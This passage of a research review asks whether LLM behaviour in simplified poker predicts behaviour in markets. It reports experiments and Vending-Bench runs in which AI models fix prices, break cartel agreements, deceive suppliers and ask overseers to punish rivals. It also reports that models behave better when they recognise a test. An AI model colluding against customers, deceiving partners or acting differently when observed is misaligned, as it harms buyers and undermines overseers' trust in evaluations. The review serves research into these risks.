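Fish and colleagues searched the models' written plans for mentions of a price war and found them in only 239 of 88,419 sentences, 221 of which were about avoiding one. The researchers then reset the runs to early periods, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by an average of $0.039. When the replacement sentence was about undercutting, prices fell by $0.038. The procedure also erased the model's other notes, but the erasure cannot explain both results because the two kinds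 of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

The evidence for actual punishment is weaker. With the instructions that led to the higher prices, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by an average of only about 1 cent in the next period. If a seller permanently lowered its price from $1.92 to $1.66 and its rival kept responding at that average rate, the rival's price would fall by only about 5 cents, and the first seller would earn about $39 per period instead of $34. Rivals might react more strongly to a cut that large, which an average over mostly ordinary price changes would not show. But when Fish and colleagues paired the two versions of the instructions, the seller with the version about lower prices undercut its rival and earned more than it did.

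An instruction to prefer earlier profits to later ones also barely changed average prices, which were $1.685 with it and $1.689 without it. Human subjects in laboratory markets, however, collude less when future profits count for less. GPT-4's high prices therefore seem to have depended more on its tendency to avoid starting a price war than on retaliation that would have made one unprofitable.

### What makes the collusion break down

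Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers instead of the wording. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, in the same market. The prompt included each seller's discount factor, which was 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for a short-sighted one. They ran each condition ten times and stopped each run when prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

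| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted models | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient models, only one of which sees its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Patient model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| Patient model and a Q-learning program that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% |
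| Patient models with 32 billion and 14 billion parameters | $1.78 | 21% |

Compared with the baseline of two patient models, making one model short-sighted or hiding its rival's prices from it cut the price increase by more than half. The theory predicts a fall, but a larger one. A seller with a discount factor of 0 can never meet the patience condition, so prices in the short-sighted model's market should have fallen to $1.47.

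When the sellers were models of different sizes, they took more than twice as long to settle on a price, but the final price was almost the same. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger model held its price fairly steady and the smaller one gradually moved its price towards it. Mixing strong and weak models therefore does not by itself prevent collusion. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program did stop prices from settling, but while the program was still learning, prices were 8% above the competitive level, slightly higher than when one seller could not see its rival's prices.

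#### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient models. They measured every result against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and concluded that five sellers priced only 3% above it. But under their demand formula, adding sellers lowers the competitive price and raises the monopoly price, so the table compares each result with the benchmarks calculated for that number of sellers.

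| Number of sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Average price charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 |

Measured this way, three sellers reached the full monopoly price, and five still charged about 15% more than the competitive price. The 15% figure is a low estimate because the five sellers never settled on a price, and Keppo and colleagues recorded the lowest one at the end of each run. Collusion weakened with four and five sellers, as it does among people in laboratory markets.

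Five sellers can sustain the monopoly price if their discount factor is at least about 0.62. These sellers had a discount factor of 0.95, so impatience does not explain the decline. They had enough reason to keep prices high but failed to coordinate on a price. Two poker partners with a joint plan do not have this problem.

#### A different model in the same market

Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. Two patient sellers charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price. If prices stayed at that level, each seller would earn only about $2 more per period than under competition, while the higher prices would cost buyers about $60 in total. This resembles the result in Cleanup, where the partners' private channel ruined the other players' harvest without improving their own.

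Differences between the sellers lowered GPT-5-mini's prices too, but only to $2.00 when one seller was short-sighted and $2.09 when one could not see its rival's prices, both still above the monopoly price. Both differences therefore weakened the price increase in both models, but which one had the larger effect depended on the model. The sizes of the effects did not match at all. Two short-sighted GPT-5-mini sellers charged $1.05, barely above cost, when $1.47 would have earned them far more. Two patient sellers instructed to avoid collusion also charged $1.05. Such an instruction could protect buyers, but the firms writing the instructions have little reason to include it.

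### Auctions, quantities and messages

Bidders can also collude by keeping their bids low. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4 in repeated auctions in which two bidders place the same value on an item, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. In equilibrium, both bid the full value and make no profit. Bidders whose instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, the same as if both had always bid 77% of it. Those whose instructions mentioned that higher bids win more often averaged 0.6%. Each version had only 12 runs, but the difference is large.

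In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the total on sale determines the price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) tested a version with several products and found that language models cooperated by dividing the market between them. Firms can collude this way without matching each other's prices, so a regulator who looked only for matching prices could miss it.

The sellers in those experiments could not talk to each other. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) simulated markets in which buyers and sellers continuously make offers, and found that letting sellers communicate directly increased their tendency to collude. This agrees with Liar's Bar, where a private channel helped partners coordinate, but in *Colosseum* the channel alone had at most a weak effect. In the auctions, the tendency to collude also varied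 with the model, oversight, and pressure from authority figures.

### These markets are simplified games too

A market with two sellers, one product each and a fixed demand formula simplifies a real market roughly as Kuhn poker simplifies Texas hold'em. Three of its simplifications probably make collusion look easier than it is. First, two sellers can watch each other and settle on a price more easily than many sellers could. Second, the sellers don't know the demand formula, but because it never changes, they can learn it from their sales and recognise when a rival has cut its price. Third, both sellers usually run the same model with the same instructions, so they behave similarly from the start.

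Fish and colleagues partly relaxed the last two. Prices stayed above the competitive level when demand varied slightly at random, when one product was better than the other, and when the sellers had different instructions. But small random changes are a milder test than a recession, a new product or a rival going out of business.

### Price agreements between vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, runs a less restricted market. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It starts with $500, finds suppliers by email, orders stock and sets prices. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email one another. Nobody offers them a tool for collusion or explains how it would work.

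Futurism reported that early in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price agreement that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The clearest case came in a later round with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks that cost $1.50 for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it lowered its own price to $2.14. Claude's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Claude also charged $2.14. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the simulated management to punish Claude for breaking the agreement.

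The patience condition helps explain why the agreement failed. If three machines share the market equally at $2.15, each earns about 22 cents for every bottle the three sell in total. A machine that charges $2.14 and takes every customer earns 64 cents. After the others match its price, it earns 21 cents, almost as much as before the cut, so matching a one-cent cut barely punishes it. To deter the cut, the other sellers would have to charge well below $2.14 for some time.

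The year also has a known end. Nobody can punish cheating on the last day, so in theory sellers will cheat that day whatever happened earlier. That leaves them no reason to keep prices high the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Keppo and colleagues avoided this problem by not telling their sellers how long the game would last.

Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena runs, but it broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. It also tried to divide the market by product type and offered competitors wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) confirms the main events. Counting agreements would overstate how long prices stayed high in this round, just as counting messages overstated how often collusion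 succeeded in *Colosseum*.

The rate of collusion varies from one round to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier versions did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model in its round to initiate price collusion. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a difference that chance would produce about one time in ten. Fable 5 may have formed more cartels partly because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents.

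In the most recent round, in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four games. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that they did not collude, though all three deceived suppliers. This may mean newer models collude less, but each round has different opponents and only a few games. After the earlier round with Opus 5, the researchers also acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation and that there were too few observations for confident comparisons.

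### Evidence from real markets

The best field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of the spread of pricing algorithms among German petrol stations. According to Keppo and colleagues, its main finding was that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted an algorithm. This pattern points to weaker competition, because an algorithm that raised margins simply by forecasting demand better should have helped a station whatever its neighbours did.

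This inference depends on accurate adoption dates. Wrongly counting a station as an early adopter would blur the comparison between markets where one station uses an algorithm and markets where all of them do. Stations also choose when to adopt, and may do so when local conditions are already changing. Even if the algorithms did weaken competition, higher margins cannot be used alone to tell whether the algorithms punished price cuts or just reacted so quickly that cutting prices stopped being worthwhile.

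Newer evidence covers more industries but is less informative about collusion. Fish and colleagues cite *The Rise of AI Pricing* (2026), in which Adams, Fang and colleagues found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. The share of pricing jobs that involve AI has risen more than tenfold since 2010. Collusion could explain the faster markup growth, but so could better forecasts, charging different customers different prices, or existing differences between early adopters and other firms.

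None of this evidence is about language models. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among companies that have started using generative AI for pricing, but Keppo and colleagues note that such systems are too new to have produced large-scale public data.

The United States Department of Justice reached a settlement with RealPage over the use of competitors' nonpublic information in pricing algorithms. Keppo and colleagues see their result on data access as support for this approach. This support is limited because they hid ordinary price histories rather than confidential data, and because GPT-5-mini's prices stayed above the monopoly level even when one seller could not see the other's prices.

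### What poker can and cannot predict

Poker is most relevant to markets where sellers give secret discounts, because a seller there has to infer from its own sales whether a rival has cheated. Suppose a rival cheats in 5% of periods, which always reduces the seller's sales, and weak demand reduces them in 10% of the other periods. After a drop in sales, the probability that the rival cheated is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.095), or about one in three. A seller that started a price war after every drop would punish an honest rival about two times out of three.

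Players make this kind of inference in Kuhn poker when they estimate an opponent's card from a bet. Sobotka and colleagues found that language models update such estimates badly as a game goes on. If the same fault affects pricing, models should find collusion harder to maintain when prices are secret, because they would overlook some cheating and punish some honest behaviour. Prices fell when one seller could not see the other's prices, which is consistent with this, but any seller would have had trouble colluding without that information, however well it reasoned.

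The poker studies of collusion include nothing like the punishment that supports high prices, because the colluding players already have a reason to help each other. A long series of three-player hands between self-interested players would allow retaliation, but would still omit other forces that limit price collusion. High prices attract new sellers, whereas a poker table has a fixed number of seats. Customers can also buy less when prices rise. In the standard market, each of the two sellers sells about 36 units at the monopoly price, compared with 47 at the competitive price. A poker player outside the collusion can fold, but cannot reduce the amount at stake for everyone as customers can.

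Two models allow a direct but very small comparison between card games and markets. In the Arena, Claude Opus 5 organised cartels more persistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. In Zeng and Rudzicz's Liar's Bar tests, Claude Opus 5 was also much more willing to accept a private channel described as unfair, but GPT-5.6 Sol was more willing to accept the secret hint. A researcher using the card game to predict which model is more likely to fix prices would therefore get a different answer depending on which offer they tested.

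## How much do wording, opponents and stakes change strategic behaviour?

A game's equilibrium depends only on its rules and payoffs, but players may also respond to how a researcher describes the game, who they think their opponent is and how much money is involved. A result from a small poker game could reflect these details as much as the rules and payoffs. Economists and psychologists have studied these influences in people for decades, sometimes using simplified poker.

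### People in simplified poker

In *Randomization and Adaptive Learning in a Simplified Poker Game* (Rapoport and colleagues, 1997), thirty pairs of people played three small poker games in which one player had information that the other lacked. Neither individual players nor the group as a whole followed the equilibrium. The informed players bluffed too rarely, and the uninformed players called too often.

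Players changed how they played with experience. A simple learning model, in which moves that have succeeded become more likely, followed the general trends in bluffing and calling, but only on the assumption that players learned nothing from hands in which they had no decision to make. People also consistently played differently when they decided move by move than in the strategically equivalent games used in earlier studies, where they chose a complete strategy at the start.

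*Bluffing and betting behavior in a simplified poker game* (Seale and Phelan, 2009) reports that subjects did not adopt the equilibrium strategy even in a game designed so that it needed no randomising. The 120 subjects played against a computer that either followed the equilibrium or used fictitious play to learn and exploit their habits. People are bad at acting randomly, which might explain why they miss equilibria that require it, but this result shows that it cannot be the whole explanation for departures from equilibrium.

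#### Does experience help?

Van Essen and Wooders (2013), in *Blind Stealing*, compared 34 students who played poker online with 42 students who had no poker experience. The experienced group had played for more than four years on average. The game was a tiny version of Texas hold'em with one ace and three kings. The "small blind" antes one chip, the "big blind" antes two, and each receives a card. The small blind either folds or bets three more chips, and the big blind then folds or calls with two more. If the big blind calls, an ace wins the pot of eight chips and two kings split it.

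A player should always bet or call with the ace. In equilibrium, the small blind also bets half the time with a king. A big blind who holds a king and faces a bet is then equally likely to be up against an ace or another king. Compared with folding, calling loses two chips against an ace and gains two against a king, so the big blind is indifferent, and in equilibrium calls three times in four. The small blind gains 1/8 of a chip per hand on average but would lose 1/4 if the opponent could see their card, so the option of bluffing is worth 3/8 of a chip per hand.

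The two players in each pair started with 100 chips each and played up to 200 hands. A player who finished with *k* chips had a *k*/200 chance of winning $50, so each chip added half a percentage point to that chance. Cautious players therefore had no reason to protect a lead.

Both groups bet more often than in equilibrium, though the poker players came closer to the equilibrium rate. The novices also called too often, while the poker players called at the equilibrium rate. These are averages, and too many individuals in both groups departed from equilibrium for the theory to hold. The novices improved as they played, and Van Essen and Wooders no longer found a difference between the two groups' rates in the second half of the match. About a hundred hands of practice made up for much of the difference in experience, at least in this game.

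Players should always bet an ace, so the excess bets must have been bluffs. Players in Rapoport and colleagues' experiment had bluffed too little. So even among people, behaviour in a small poker game doesn't reliably show whether players will bluff too much or too little in other games. Inexperienced players did, however, call too often in both experiments.

Some of the poker players also uploaded records of their online games, and those who bet aggressively online bet aggressively in the laboratory too. This is direct evidence that behaviour can carry over between full poker and a four-card game, but the behaviour was a personal habit, which need not bring a player closer to equilibrium.

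### The dispute over professionals

Professional athletes also have to be unpredictable. Earlier studies of first serves in tennis and penalty kicks in football found that professionals mix their choices much as theory predicts. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) tested whether this skill carries over to the laboratory by having Spanish professional footballers play two abstract games. According to Van Essen and Wooders, the footballers followed the equilibrium exactly in one game and very nearly in the other, which was modelled on a penalty kick.

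The first game came from an experiment by O'Neill (1987). Each player secretly chooses a joker or one of three number cards. The first player wins if both choose the joker or if they choose different number cards, and the second player wins otherwise. In equilibrium, both choose the joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time. Against an opponent who plays this way, every card gives the first player a 40% chance of winning.

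Levitt, List and Reiley (2010) could not reproduce the result with American professional footballers or professional poker players. Their footballers deviated further from equilibrium in O'Neill's game than the poker players or students did.

Wooders (2010) then reanalysed the Spanish data and found that the players had been closer to the expected proportions than random play would produce. A player who chooses the joker at random with a probability of 0.4 for 100 rounds will choose 40 jokers on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 4.9. Roughly a third of such players should therefore end up at least five jokers away from 40. If almost everybody in a group chose close to 40, they would seem to be balancing their totals rather than choosing at random. An attentive opponent could exploit that, because a player who has used too few jokers will soon choose more.

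These studies give little reason to think that skill at being unpredictable carries over to abstract games. They are a weaker test of whether it carries over to games that resemble the one in which it was learned. When Levitt and colleagues surveyed their footballers, none volunteered that the experiment had reminded them of penalty kicks. Van Essen and Wooders kept the vocabulary of poker for this reason. They cite an earlier experiment by Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) in which a realistic business description helped Chinese managers play strategically but made little difference to students. A familiar setting seems to help mainly people with relevant experience.

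Levitt and List gave broader reasons for caution in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (2007). People in a laboratory know that a researcher is watching them. The description of the task can bring moral norms to mind, the sums are usually small, and the volunteers may differ from the people who choose to work in a particular market. Experiments also limit what people can do and how long they can take. Levitt and List were mainly concerned with generosity, where a person may give up money to look or feel decent. Bluffing in poker breaks no norm, so observation should distort it less than it distorts cheating or collusion.

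### The same payoffs in a different story

Researchers can test framing in language models by keeping a game's payoffs fixed and changing its description. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) separates strategic reasoning from responses to context in this way, drawing on a 2023 study in which Lorè and Heydari placed the same four games in settings such as a meeting of chief executives and a chat between friends. GPT-3.5 responded strongly to the setting but reasoned poorly about the game, while GPT-4 and Llama 2 responded to both the setting and the game.

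In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and other models of its time. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 10 and the other earns nothing. One opponent defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. Against this opponent, GPT-4 cooperated at first, then defected in every remaining round.

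By not returning to cooperation, GPT-4 earned 90 points instead of the 72 it would have earned by cooperating again in round 2, while its opponent earned 10 instead of 82. Akata and colleagues then changed the order and names of the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, and added two cover stories. GPT-4 still almost never returned to cooperation, except in two versions that used coins. But when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started cooperating again.

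Wording can therefore change a model's play in two ways. New labels don't change the problem, so a strategic player should ignore them, and GPT-4's play was mostly stable when the labels changed. A remark about mistakes is a reason to interpret the first defection differently. People also become more forgiving when they hear it, and GPT-4 responded to it sensibly.

The results were similar in Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to make the same choice but prefer different options. A match earns 10 points for the player who gets their preferred option and 7 for the other, and a mismatch earns nothing. People often take turns. Against a partner who alternated, GPT-4 always chose its own preferred option, so it earned 50 points over ten rounds instead of the 85 it would have earned by taking turns. Changing the labels, units or cover story did not make it take turns.

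Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 could correctly predict its partner's choices from round 5, and that it started taking turns when the prompt made it predict the partner's move before choosing its own. The same prompting also improved coordination with human players in an experiment with 195 people. A gap between what a model can work out and what it does, like the one in the enlarged Kuhn poker, may therefore depend partly on the order of the steps in the prompt.

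Later work gives less reason to expect such stability. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that changing the prompt's language sometimes affected play as much as changing the model. Gemma's betting with the queen in Kuhn poker also differed between Malay and Hebrew prompts. In *Playing games with Large language models* (2025), outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma shifted between cooperative and competitive depending on the prompt's design.

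*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found that the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families. The word is ambiguous in a prisoner's dilemma. It could mean defecting, because that always gives a player a higher payoff, or cooperating, because both players do better if they both cooperate. A prompt that makes one model tougher may therefore not do the same to another.

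### Disguising a familiar game

Language models' training data probably includes the standard games and their solutions, so a good result may reflect memory instead of reasoning. Researchers can test for this by changing the game so that the memorised solution is no longer correct.

In the guessing game, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone guessed at random, the average would be about 50 and the target about 33. A player who expects others to guess 33 should guess 22, and so on down to the equilibrium of 0. The reasoning is shorter with two players, because the target is below the average of their guesses and so the lower guess wins. In a dataset of people playing the two-player game, 11.9% of students and 37.7% of experts chose 0.

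Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, gave this version to two Anthropic models, the small Claude 3.5 Haiku and the larger Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sonnet chose 0 in 2 of 100 trials with a plain prompt, but in 52 when the prompt first asked what kind of situation this was, what kind of person the player was and what such a person should do. These questions made much less difference when the prompt also described the player as an expert or a novice.

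Trencsenyi and colleagues then changed the range to 100–200. The lower guess still wins, so the best choice is now 100, and familiar answers such as 0, 22 and 33 are no longer allowed. Sonnet gave more invalid answers than Haiku. To compare the valid ones, they subtracted 100 from each guess and measured how far, on average, the guesses had moved from those in the original game. With the plain prompt, Haiku's guesses moved by 2.7 points and Sonnet's by 16.0.

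They suspect that the larger model relied more on its training data. This is plausible, but the game remains easy to recognise after a change of range. The test also does not distinguish between reliance on memorised solutions and failure to follow the new limits. It does show that the model that plays better in the familiar game can be less reliable after a small change, so testing a model only on standard Kuhn poker can be misleading.

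### Who the opponent is

People also change their strategy depending on who they think they are facing. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player guessing game for a £3 prize, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The last two rows of the table exclude a session in which the game against people was the first task.

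| | Against people | Against language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess | 29 | 23 |
| Chose 0 | 4.2% | 15.3% |
| Chose 0, three sessions | 5.6% | 16.7% |
| Difference in average guess, three sessions | | 4.1 lower |

The students guessed lower against the language models than against people, mainly because more of them chose 0. But they always played against people first, so they may have understood the game better by the time they played the models. Without the session most open to this objection, the difference in average guesses was no longer statistically significant, and the difference in how many students chose 0 was only marginal.

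Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models would reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize. Both beliefs were wrong, as the models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, each guessed 50. The students still won, because any lower number, including 0, beats two guesses of 50. In hold'em or a negotiation, a player who overestimated an opponent this badly could lose a lot.

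#### Models that face their own copies

A language model can play against a copy of itself. In ordinary game theory, a player should defect in a single prisoner's dilemma because defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) questions whether this advice suits two agents that may use the same model to decide. Under the alternative, evidential decision theory, a player treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar player will choose.

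Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability *r*, and the payoffs are those of Akata and colleagues. On this view, cooperating has an expected value of 8*r*, and defecting has an expected value of 5*r* + 10(1 − *r*). Cooperation is better when

8*r* > 10 − 5*r*, so *r* > 10/13 ≈ 0.77

The paper finds that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate. It also cites a 2026 evaluation by Anthropic in which more capable models had more favourable attitudes towards evidential reasoning, so this effect could grow as models improve.

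Za and colleagues found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices did. The models were therefore responding to the expected match in behaviour rather than to the opponent being a copy.

Matching behaviour helps only when both players should do the same thing. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), which covers about 53,000 plays of various games, information that the other player was a copy helped in some games that reward matching choices but hurt in games where the players needed to take different roles. Two copies that reason identically and reach the same firm choice never take different roles, whereas independent coin tosses would give them different roles half the time.

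Two-player Kuhn poker would not show this effect, because its players gain nothing by cooperating. Two sellers that knew they were running the same model might find it easier to keep their prices equally high, but harder to divide a market between them.

### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a person in a laboratory, a language model has to infer from its prompt whether researchers are testing it. If it infers that they are, it may behave better, and the tests would then understate how often it cheats or colludes in ordinary use. Tests could also overstate this if a model treats a scenario as only a game in which nobody can be hurt.

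*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.92 for people. Both models and people recognised tests more easily when the material showed an agent carrying out a task than when it showed a chat. But a model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily consider whether it is being tested when nobody asks.

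In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, when their reasoning showed awareness of a test. Their experiments indicated that this awareness was one cause of the reduction. Those models are now old, but newer ones still notice when they are being tested, as in the vending-machine round with Claude Opus 5.

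Recognising a test should change a model's poker scores less than its results on collusion. A model can hardly play much better because it recognises a poker benchmark, but it can decline to use a secret channel if it recognises a test of honesty. Levitt and List's concern about observation in human experiments therefore applies to language models too, and most strongly to behaviour a developer would disapprove of. Making a test more realistic reduces this problem only if the model fails to recognise it as a test.

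### Money and textbook answers

Economists pay their subjects so that careless choices cost them money. A language model has no money to lose, so a larger prize in its prompt is only another change of wording. In theory, multiplying every payoff by the same number should not matter to a player who cares only about the average result. For example, the patience condition for colluding sellers also applies to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With Akata and colleagues' payoffs, the required discount factor is (10 − 8)/(10 − 5), or 0.4, and it remains 0.4 if every point becomes a thousand dollars. Raising only the bet in a poker game, however, changes the equilibrium.

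*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* found that models' cooperation varied with the incentives. This is weak evidence of how people would behave with real money, or how a model would behave when its decisions cost a company real money. The rewards used to train a model are closer to a person's pay, but an outside researcher cannot vary them from one test to the next.

Language models have a different advantage over most human subjects, since their training data includes the solutions. The human experiments suggest that knowledge is most useful when the setting prompts people to recall it, and the effect of three extra questions on Sonnet's guesses is consistent with this. Models can also fail to carry out a solution that was in their training data. The right strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each move a third of the time, but in *Playing games with Large language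 models* the models' supposedly random choices were often heavily biased, a weakness people share.

Newer models may be better at applying their knowledge. Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, compared three ordinary models with three that reason at length before answering. In a 2025 version of the study, the reasoning models often matched or exceeded people in three classic games, while the ordinary ones showed little strategic ability. GPT-4's inflexible play in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to current systems, although classic games are the ones most likely to appear in a model's training data.

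Agreement between models seems to depend on the kind of game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found across 38 games that models from different companies and generations have become alike in competitive play but not in their willingness to cooperate. This may be because textbooks give one answer for a two-player zero-sum game but many for a repeated game with shared gains. Whatever the cause, a finding about bluffing in two-player poker is more likely to hold for the next model than one about collusion.

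Researchers can still predict some of this variation. Za and colleagues observed a model in 5 to 10 scenarios and used the results to forecast its behaviour in others. Their forecasts explained about half of the variation on average, and up to 70%. The predicted scenarios were also games, so the forecasts have not been tested in settings without specified payoffs.

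## What richer environments would test whether the findings generalise?

No published study appears to have tested the same AI agents in small poker and in a deployed task. Shadarevian and colleagues came closest. They ranked models on generated betting games, then had ten of them play a simulated market and a contract negotiation. In the market, two sellers competed over many periods, carrying their production capacity from one period to the next, and the game ended at a random time. The rank correlation with the betting games was 0.78 for the market and 0.82 for the negotiation.

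These figures measure skill at earning more than the other player, and the researchers did not test collusion. The only comparison of collusion in a card game with collusion in a market covers two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its result depended on which secret tool the models were offered.

*EpiAgent* (2026) also uses both Kuhn poker and a bargaining game. It trains a language model to guess the other player's private information before choosing a move, and rewards guesses that help predict what the other player does next. The trained models beat rival methods in both games, but this doesn't show that a model's result in Kuhn poker predicts its result in bargaining.

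### Eight properties to add

A market differs from simplified poker in many ways, so if a finding failed to carry over, nobody would know which difference was responsible. Researchers could find out by adding the market's properties to simplified poker one at a time.

| Property | Poker finding it could overturn | Environments that have it |
|---|---|---|
| More players | Equilibrium play is safe against any opponent | Coup, Diplomacy |
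| Gains that players can share | The models that win the most chips are the best ones to use | Negotiation games, Melting Pot |
| Repeated meetings with remembered identities | Reasoning about the opponent adds little | Repeated prisoner's dilemma, repeated markets |
| Free conversation | Models deceive too rarely | Werewolf, Diplomacy with negotiation |
| Open-ended actions | Models almost always make legal moves | Simulated organisations |
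| Uncertain rules | Leading models break even against perfect play | Negotiation with hidden preferences |
| Outside parties who respond | Colluders gain exactly what others lose | Markets with customers and new sellers |
| Real consequences | Models readily accept secret tools | Small trials with real money |

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) shows how to vary one property of a game at a time. In each period, two copies of a language model choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. A player does best by attacking alone, second best if neither attacks, third best if both attack, and worst if it is attacked while doing nothing. Four models each played 20 games of the basic version and 20 of each variation.

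| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Basic | 65% |
| With a third player | 81% |
| Players know that the game lasts ten periods | 100% |
| Players can send public messages | 42.5% |

#### More players

Attacks increase with a third player partly because one attack is enough to end the game, and each added player is another who might attack. GPT-5 Mini, for example, played 25% of its two-player games without an attack. If the copies chose independently, each refrained from attacking half the time, so three copies would all refrain in only 12.5% of games. The same calculation for all four models predicts attacks in about 71% of three-player games. Most of the remaining increase came from Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic version but did so in 30% of its three-player games.

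Coup would add players while keeping poker's bluffing. Each player has two hidden character cards and can claim the power of any character, whether or not they hold that card. Anyone may challenge the claim, and whoever is wrong loses a card. A player who bluffs at a sensible rate against each opponent can still lose if the others agree to challenge only the leader.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power. They negotiate in private, write secret orders that are carried out simultaneously, and are free to break their promises. An alliance can eliminate the strongest player, so the skill that wins at two-player poker may not be enough.

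#### Gains that players can share

In Shadarevian and colleagues' negotiation, the ranking from the betting games predicted how much each model earned, but its correlation with the total value that both sides gained was only 0.54. A model that is good at winning chips may therefore be better at claiming a large share of a deal than at finding a deal that suits both sides.

One kind of mistake does seem to carry over. In the betting games, the weaker models lost the most by calling bets with bad hands, such as the jack in Kuhn poker. The same sort of error appeared in the negotiation, where, with one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals worth less to them than walking away. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated procurement, likewise found that more capable models more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off.

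Melting Pot, a collection of games from Google DeepMind that includes Cleanup, would also test sharing by placing trained agents with unfamiliar partners, who may cooperate or take advantage of them.

#### Repeated meetings

In Shadarevian and colleagues' study, where models played single deals, those that reasoned more about their opponent did not win more. But models' results improved by 0.72 chips per game when the researchers described the program they were playing against. Information about the opponent was evidently useful, and playing the same opponent repeatedly would give models a chance to learn it.

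Whether players know when a game will end matters a great deal. Every version of Chupilkin's game lasted at most ten periods, but only the players who knew this attacked in every game. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) hid the end of a 15-round prisoner's dilemma in which players could make promises, and cooperation stayed between 89% and 95%. Chupilkin's game also stops at the first attack, so no player can punish another. Testing the effect of reputation requires a game in which players meet again after a betrayal.

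#### Free conversation

Werewolf depends almost entirely on conversation. A few players are secretly werewolves, who eliminate one villager each night, and each day all the players debate and vote on whom to eliminate. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which language models playing Werewolf claimed false identities, invented stories and manipulated the group. A model that bluffs too rarely with a jack in simplified poker could still deceive other players in all these ways.

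Diplomacy offers a more controlled test because people already play it both with and without negotiation. Researchers could run the same models in both versions and compare the results. They should examine the conversations as well as the final scores. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that many earlier studies of language models emphasised final scores.

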